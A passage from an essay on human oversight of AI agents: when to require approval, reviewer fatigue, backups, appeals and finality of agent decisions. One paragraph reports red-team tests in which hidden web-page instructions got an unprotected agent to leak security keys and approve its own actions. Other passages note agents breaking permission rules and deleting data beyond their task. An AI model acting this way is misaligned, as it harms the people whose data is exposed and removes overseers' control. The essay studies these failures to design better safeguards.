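| **Contestation** | How can the customer have the decision looked at again? | 1 |

The counts for the first two stages refer to limits on an agent's authority and to the tools through which it acts. The stages have to connect for the same action. For example, a company might keep a perfect record of deletions and have an excellent complaints department, but if its complaints staff cannot see the record, they cannot tell the customer what happened.

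Checkpoints were partly visible in 40 of the 63 documents, usually because the document mentioned human involvement but didn't say when it took place or what it covered. A statement such as "a human oversees our agent" would normally fall into this group, because it could describe an employee who checks 600 accounts against their payments or one who only clicks a button at five o'clock.

The audit measures what these documents make public, so it can't show how many agents lack a checkpoint or a backup. Companies may have controls that they don't describe, and researchers writing about what an agent can do have little reason to explain a complaints procedure. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with plenty of technical detail rather than a representative sample, and relied on one main coder, with no independent second coder. But a few doubtful classifications couldn't explain the difference between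 40 and 6.

### Whose decision is an unread approval?

If the employee approves the list without reading it, she has still made a decision. The deletions go ahead on her authority, and she can't later say she had nothing to do with them. But she decided only to accept whatever the agent had selected. She made no judgment about the customer who logged in last week, because she didn't know this customer was on the list.

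It doesn't follow that she deserves most of the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied several well-known accidents involving automated systems and how the media covered them. She uses "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people blame someone who had only limited control over the system. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, explains that this part protects the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

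The employee would be in this position if the company gave her five minutes to review 40,000 accounts and then told customers that "a member of staff approved the deletions". The statement would be true, but it would lead customers to direct their anger at the person with the least power to prevent the loss. In 2022 the scholar Ben Green made a related argument about policies that require people to oversee governments' algorithms. He argued that people often can't do the checking required, and that the policies make flawed algorithms seem acceptable.

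One reply is that the employee accepted the job. She knew her approval was supposed to protect customers, she was paid to give it, and nobody forced her to click. Like a lifeguard who reads instead of watching the swimmers, she can't complain that people blame her just for being nearby.

The company's reply is good if she could have done the job. If she had 100 minutes and a list that showed payments, and spent the time on her phone, she failed in a duty she had accepted. Even if she had only five minutes, she could have told her manager that this wasn't enough, or refused to approve the list. By approving it, she assured other people that someone had checked it. She is responsible for that false assurance, even if no check she could have made would have found the 200 accounts.

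But accepting a role doesn't give anyone the means to perform it. Like the forest ranger whose matches were in a puddle, she isn't to blame for a loss she couldn't have prevented. Reviewers may also overestimate how much they catch, as the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* did. And an employee who would lose her job for holding up the list is less free to refuse than the reply assumes.

Dissanayake and colleagues conclude that leaving the final approval to a person is not enough to establish meaningful human responsibility. That seems right about responsibility for the particular mistake, though the reviewer still has to answer for approving a list she didn't read. The manager who designed the approval step has to answer for it too. If he knew nobody could check the list in the time allowed, he is more to blame than she is, since he could have given her more time or a shorter list.

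### People who never delegated anything

The customers did not choose the agent or hire the employee, and many of them may not know that either exists. Agents also affect some people who have no connection with the company or user. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes an agent that removed another member from a waitlist while testing what it could do with a booking system. The agent reported that it couldn't restore the person's place. The user could ask what had happened, but the person who lost the place had no way to contact the agent.

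Shi and DiFranzo found that 30 of their 63 documents clearly recognised effects on third parties, but only one clearly described a way to contest a decision. That document was about designing AI systems that people can challenge and didn't describe a working agent.

The customers would be good reviewers of their own account deletions. A customer knows whether she logged in last week, doesn't depend on the faulty field, and needs only a few seconds to check one account. But she has no way to stop the deletion in time. The company could give her one by writing to her two weeks beforehand with a link that keeps the account open. A notice in the phone app would be especially useful, since all 200 customers use the app. Some customers would still miss the message, so the company shouldn't treat silence as agreement.

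Under Shi and DiFranzo's account of contestation, a customer who finds out afterwards should be able to identify the action, reach someone responsible for reviewing it, and obtain a remedy. The company would therefore need a complaints form that works without a login, since she lost hers when her account was deleted. It would also have to keep some evidence after the deletion, such as the dates of her last login and last payment. More extensive records could intrude on customers' privacy.

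Whoever handles her complaint must be able to do more than apologise. If a copy of the account survives, that person should be able to restore it. Otherwise the company may have to rebuild her invoices from bank records or pay her for the loss. The person must also check evidence other than the agent's own note. If the complaints department simply repeats the note's "inactive since 2023" to her, the company has given her another review in name only.

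## Which decisions need a checkpoint, and which can be left final?

A real review of the deletion list takes an employee 100 minutes a day. She can't give the same attention to every email the company's agents send and every file they change, so the company has to decide which actions should wait for her review. It can start with five rough estimates.

### A rule for when to check

Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, and L the loss if it is. Let r be the share of that loss the company can recover afterwards, after paying for the recovery. If nobody checks the action, the company can expect to lose p × (1 − r) × L. A reviewer who sees the action before it runs has a chance d of catching an error, and her check costs c. The check pays when

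p × d × (1 − r) × L > c

Suppose an action has a 1% chance of being wrong, a mistake would cost $50,000, and a reviewer catches 60% of mistakes at a cost of $5 per check. If the company can't recover any of the loss, the check is worth 0.01 × 0.6 × $50,000, or $300. If it can recover 99% of the loss, the check is worth only $3, which is less than it costs, so the company does better to let the action run and repair the occasional mistake.

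With these numbers, the check costs more than it saves only if the company can recover more than about 98.3% of the loss. A company that expects to recover 90% should still check, because the check is worth $30. Overestimating recovery is therefore expensive, and people probably do overestimate it, judging by how rarely Sufi agreed with his own registry that an action was exactly restorable.

The company also has to decide what counts as one action. Suppose that on any night there is a 2% chance that a fault puts 200 active customers on the deletion list, and that each lost account does $100 of damage. Checking all 40,000 accounts would cost about $4,000 at $36 an hour and save at most $400 on average. But checking a random sample of 600 would cost $60 and have a 95% chance of including an active account. If the employee recognises that account and holds the whole batch, her check saves $380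 on average. Checking the batch this way pays because one fault causes all 200 errors. If the agent's mistakes were unrelated, she would learn much less about the others from finding one.

### Too many requests

The rule treats d as fixed, but d falls when reviewers see too many requests. Among Anthropic's paid testers, it fell from about 17% to about 5%. The table shows the value of checking the $50,000 action at those two rates and at a more optimistic 60%.

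| Chance of catching the error | Nothing recoverable | 90% recoverable | 99% recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| **60%** | $300 | $30 | $3 |
| **17%** | $85 | $8.50 | $0.85 |
| **5%** | $25 | $2.50 | $0.25 |

Even a tired reviewer is worth her $5 when the company could recover nothing. But she shouldn't see every request, because each extra one makes her worse at reviewing the others.

Suppose the company's agents take 200 such actions a day. The company could recover none of the loss from a mistake in 20 of them, and 99% of it in the other 180. If the reviewer checks only the 20, she saves the company $6,000 a day on average, and her time costs $100. If the company instead sends her all 200, and her catch rate falls in the same proportion as the testers' did, it drops from 60% to about 18%. Her checks on the 20 then save $1,800 a day, and her checks on the other 180 save $162. After paying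 $1,000 for her time, the company gains $962 a day, compared with $5,900 when she checked only the 20.

Most of that difference comes from the mistakes she now misses among the 20 dangerous actions, not from her wages. Each request makes the reviewer less attentive, so a company that counts only the seconds it takes to click "Approve" will ask for approval too often.

### What the rule leaves out

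Reviewers also stop some correct actions. If a reviewer wrongly stops 2% of correct actions, and each of these mistakes costs the company $500 in lost business, they add almost $10 to the average cost of a check. A check that costs $5 to run then has to save about $15 on average to be worthwhile.

A company may also leave harm to other people out of L, which is a more serious omission. Suppose each lost account does $100 of damage, of which $10 is the company's lost goodwill and $90 is the time the customer spends rebuilding her invoices. If the company counts only its own losses, it will value the nightly sample at $38 and skip it, since it costs $60. If it counts the customers' losses too, the sample is worth $380. The customers never agreed to bear this risk, so the company should count their losses in full. Liability for negligence gives it a reason to do so, but only if the customers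 can find out what happened and prove it.

The rule also adds losses together as if they were interchangeable. A company can't simply weigh what an applicant loses by being wrongly turned down for a job against the cost of a reviewer's time, which is one reason the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of some systems regardless of how the costs compare. The estimates are also guesses. Nobody knows whether a new agent makes a certain kind of mistake 1% or 0.1% of the time, and that difference changes the value of a check tenfold. The rule is most useful when the two sides differ so much that a tenfold error wouldn't matter, as with an irreversible $50,000 mistake and a $5 check.

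### The value of waiting

An irreversible action can be worth holding back even when nobody could find anything wrong with it. Suppose an agent proposes to delete an archive of old invoices. Deleting it today would save $3,000 in storage, but there is a 10% chance that tax auditors will ask for the invoices, and not having them would then cost $20,000. The expected loss is $2,000, so deletion saves $1,000 on average, and a careful reviewer who knew only this would approve it.

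But suppose the audit ends next month, and the company will then know whether it needs the invoices. Storing them until then costs $200. There is a 90% chance that the company can then delete them and save the remaining $2,800, and a 10% chance that it will keep them and save nothing. On average, waiting saves $2,520, compared with $1,000 for deleting today.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the general argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Someone who leaves a natural area alone can still develop it later, but developing it now gives up the chance to respond to whatever people later learn about its value. They showed that this loss counts against the irreversible choice even for a decision-maker who doesn't mind risk.

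The rule for checks misses this value because it is meant to catch errors, and deleting the archive today would not be an error given what is known today. So before an irreversible step, a reviewer should ask both whether the agent is right and whether she will soon know more. If she won't, waiting costs $200 a month and gains nothing. Waiting can also be the irreversible choice, because an intruder who is copying customer records copies more of them every minute the agent that found him waits.

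### Asking by type of action

The simplest way to apply the rule is to sort actions into types and ask about the dangerous ones. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that does this with an "action guard". The prototype browses the web, runs code and handles files for a user, who can watch it work and take over.

Suppose the user asks the software to order a pizza. Before each step, the software looks up the label the developer gave that kind of action. Scrolling down the menu is "never irreversible", so the software does it at once. Uploading a file is "always irreversible", so the user has to approve or refuse it. Clicking a button is "maybe irreversible", since a click might open a list of toppings or place the order. The software therefore passes the proposed click to a separate language model, which judges whether the user needs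 to approve it.

Hart's account of legal rules helps explain why the middle category needs a judge. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, he observed that the law can forbid killing by a fairly definite rule because few circumstances change how we regard it. For conduct such as driving, where too much depends on the situation, the law requires reasonable care and leaves a court to decide later what that meant. The action guard divides actions similarly, but its judge has to decide before the click, because a mistaken "no approval needed" may be impossible to correct afterwards.

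The fixed labels also capture only part of the rule, because they reflect whether people can undo an action but not how much harm it could do or how likely it is to be wrong. Uploading a holiday photo and uploading a customer list would get the same label, although only the customer list deserves much of the user's attention.

Twelve people tried the prototype for about an hour each, on tasks such as ordering a Hawaiian pizza and comparing the prices of aquarium tickets. Six of them thought they shouldn't have to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, but participants did want to approve payments, emails and subscriptions. These preferences fit the rule, because anyone can empty a cart in seconds. Two others wanted more approvals than necessary, so the right number may also depend on the user. Four participants wanted a third option besides yes and no, presumably because the best answer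 to a proposed action is often to change it.

The study didn't measure how many errors people caught, but one participant's comments suggest how safeguards might make people less watchful. This participant felt confident leaving the agent to run several tasks because it seemed to have many safeguards. They also noticed that the agent was taking aquarium prices from somewhere other than the official website, but decided to trust it anyway.

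Magentic-UI also asks the user to approve a plan before the agent starts. One approval then covers many steps, so reviewing takes less attention. But Mozannar and colleagues found that the agent often did more in a step than the plan described, so approving a plan can't replace a checkpoint before a payment.

A person's answers can also help an agent complete more tasks. In a test on 162 research questions, Mozannar and colleagues had a second language model play a user with helpful information about each task. The agent asked this user for help in only 10% of the tasks, and the user supplied the final answer in 18%. The share of tasks completed rose from 30.3% to 51.9%. A real user might know less or answer more slowly, and the models date from 2024 and 2025, but the result suggests that the benefits of a few well-placed questions can go far beyond preventing errors.

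An approval step needs protection from the agent itself. Mozannar and colleagues tried to trick the prototype in 24 scenarios, using risky requests, fake update notices and instructions hidden in web pages. None of the attacks worked against its normal protections. When the researchers switched the protections off in a test version, hidden instructions got the agent to send out private security keys, and even to log into its own control page and approve its own actions. The better result can't be attributed to the action guard alone, because the normal version also ran in isolation from the user's files and used a browser with no saved logins.

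Some ordinary office software now requires approval for certain types of action. Microsoft's *Application card* for Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails, schedules meetings and manages files, states that the user must explicitly approve sensitive actions before they run.

### Copies, delays, second approvers and appeals

A saved copy protects against errors that no reviewer would have caught. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) proposes that the software around an agent record the existing state before any destructive action, so that it can restore that state afterward. In the $50,000 example, a copy that lets the company recover 99% of the loss saves an average of $495 per action, whereas the reviewer saves $300. A company that can afford only one of the two should often choose the copy.

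But a copy helps only if someone notices the mistake before the copy expires. If people notice half the mistakes in time, the company recovers about half of its losses, not 99%, and a check beforehand is worth about $150 again. A copy stored where the agent can delete it may be worth nothing, as PocketOS found.

A delay helps when an action would otherwise happen too fast for anyone to stop it. Writing to customers two weeks before deleting their accounts gives them time to object, and the company may also learn something new in the meantime, as it did about the audit. But if nobody is likely to check the decision during the delay, the same mistake will only happen later, so the company should require approval before the most dangerous actions.

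A second approver guards against one person's haste, error or dishonesty. If each approver independently catches 60% of mistakes, the second catches 60% of the 40% that the first missed, which is worth another $120 on the $50,000 action. But the second adds almost nothing if both rely on the same faulty login date, and may even do harm if each assumes the other has checked properly.

The second approver could also be a machine. Anthropic's automated checker blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that its testers saw. If such a checker costs a cent per action, it is worth running even on actions with 99% recovery, where it saves about $4.45. On irreversible actions, it would cut the chance of an uncaught mistake from 1% to 0.11%, and a person who catches 60% of what is left would still be worth $33, again assuming that the person and the checker miss different things. The main benefit is that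 the company can stop sending the person the 180 less dangerous requests.

An appeal catches mistakes that only the affected person can see. A customer's complaint may come too late for her account if no copy survives, but it can reveal the faulty login field and protect the next 200 customers. But an appeal is a poor substitute for a check when the people affected are unlikely to complain. A job applicant whom an agent rejects by mistake, for example, may assume that someone else was better.

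None of these designs can make disclosed information private again. Suppose an agent emails a patient's diagnosis to her employer. The clinic has no lost record to restore, and deleting the email from its own system doesn't change what the employer has read. An appeal can get the patient an apology or compensation, but it can't restore her privacy. An approval step, a delay or a second approver might have stopped the email before it reached the employer.

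If an agent leaks a password or a security key, the company can replace it, which limits the damage to what someone did with it in the meantime. But the patient can't replace her diagnosis. For information like that, r is close to zero. The surest protection, which works even when the reviewer is tired, is to keep the information away from agents that don't need it, as the researchers did by giving Magentic-UI a browser with no saved logins.

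### What Microsoft's draft code tells its models

Developers can also try to make the agent itself more careful. In September 2026 Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct for its own models (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, reports that models must work strictly within the bounds their operators request and must not expand their goals on their own, conceal what they do, or resist correction or shutdown by authorised people. Any agent they delegate work to must have limits at least as strict and must also obey an instruction to shut down.

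Staying within the operator's bounds is probably the most useful of these requirements for irreversible steps. At PocketOS, a model that kept to its assigned task would have stopped at the obstacle. The rule on delegation forbids an agent that needs approval to delete files from getting a less restricted agent to delete them. Accepting shutdown does less to prevent a mistake as sudden as the one at PocketOS.

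A model that obeys its operator's limits can still make a permanent mistake within them. The deletion agent was doing its assigned job when it read the faulty login field. To prevent that kind of loss, a developer has to tell the model to pause before steps that nobody can undo, even when it has permission to take them.

Microsoft opened the draft to six weeks of public consultation and, Gibson reports, plans to use a revised version to guide model development from 2027. It is too early to judge the draft's effect. Written rules probably won't be enough, since agents in *BABA-Bench* often broke permission rules even after reading the guidance. In the rule for checks, good instructions lower p, the chance that an action is wrong, but they don't make the action easier to undo. A company therefore shouldn't remove the checkpoint before a $50,000 payment just because the model's developer has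 told it to be careful.

### The case for finality

People often want an agent's decisions to be final, despite the risks. Much of the point of using an agent is that it works while its user does something else. One participant in the Magentic-UI study was uneasy about letting an agent act on their behalf, but still said that watching it the whole time "defeats the whole purpose".

Sometimes an agent has to act quickly to prevent harm. Hart described the legal standard of due care as a balance between preventing substantial harm and preserving other things people value. He noted that stopping to look and listen at a crossing is hardly a burden for a driver, unless he is taking a man who is bleeding to death to hospital. Delay can also be harmful when an agent detects a stolen payment card, because the thief may empty the account if the agent waits an hour for approval. The agent should block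 the card at once, especially since an employee can unblock it later.

People also need to be able to rely on decisions. Suppose an agent grants a customer a $40 refund and she spends the money. If the company could reopen the refund for a year because the agent had misread the returns policy, the approval would be worth little to her. A supplier who receives an order from a company's agent likewise wants to ship the goods without worrying that the order will be canceled next week. Reversing either decision might correct the company's mistake, but it would harm someone who had relied on it.

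Even a company that didn't care about speed or reliance would have to let someone's decision be final. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, Hart allowed that players could appeal from the scorer to a higher authority, but pointed out that the appeals must end in a judgment by people just as fallible. No set of rules can provide a remedy for every breach of them. If the company appoints a reviewer for the deletion agent, it has to decide who checks the reviewer, and then who checks that person.

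The rule for checks shows roughly when to stop adding reviewers. On the $50,000 action, a second independent reviewer is worth $120, a third $48, a fourth $19 and a fifth nearly $8. A sixth would be worth about $3 but cost $5, so the company should stop at five, although about one mistake in a hundred would get past all of them. Since real reviewers share information and blind spots, the company should probably stop well before five and spend the money on a better backup.

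Somebody must have the last word, but Hart's argument doesn't show that it should be the agent. The company can choose the person or machine least likely to make a serious mistake, and decide how long to wait before the decision becomes final. MLB, for example, chose cameras for disputed pitches and limited teams' challenges, which keeps the game moving.

The case for leaving an agent's decision final is strongest when the consequences are small or easy to repair. An agent can sort a mailbox into folders, draft a report or move a meeting without asking. It can also clear temporary files if it can reliably identify them. In an emergency, it should be free to act alone if it can choose a step that people can reverse, such as freezing a suspicious payment instead of cancelling the customer's account.

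Decisions that other people rely on, such as small refunds and routine supply orders, can be final if the company limits the amount at stake and accepts the occasional loss. The company may never recover a mistaken $40 refund, but with a 1% chance of error and a reviewer who catches 60% of errors, a check would save an average of only 24 cents per refund. A person should still review a sample of refunds occasionally, because an agent that gives the same undeserved refund to 10,000 customers would lose the company $400,000.

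The case for leaving an agent's decision final is weakest when a mistake would be large and permanent and would fall on someone who had no say. Examples include sending out medical records, deleting the only copy of a customer's invoices and publishing an accusation against a named person. These actions are seldom urgent, and nobody can legitimately expect the agent to take them without asking. An agent should not take them on its own unless waiting would cause greater harm, as it might if an emergency doctor needed an unconscious patient's records immediately.

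The deletion agent falls between these groups, and the company can move it towards the safer one. Besides writing to customers and checking a sample, the company can keep a copy of each deleted account for, say, 90 days where the law allows. If nobody has complained by then, it can let the copy expire, which makes the deletion final without anyone having to look at the account again.
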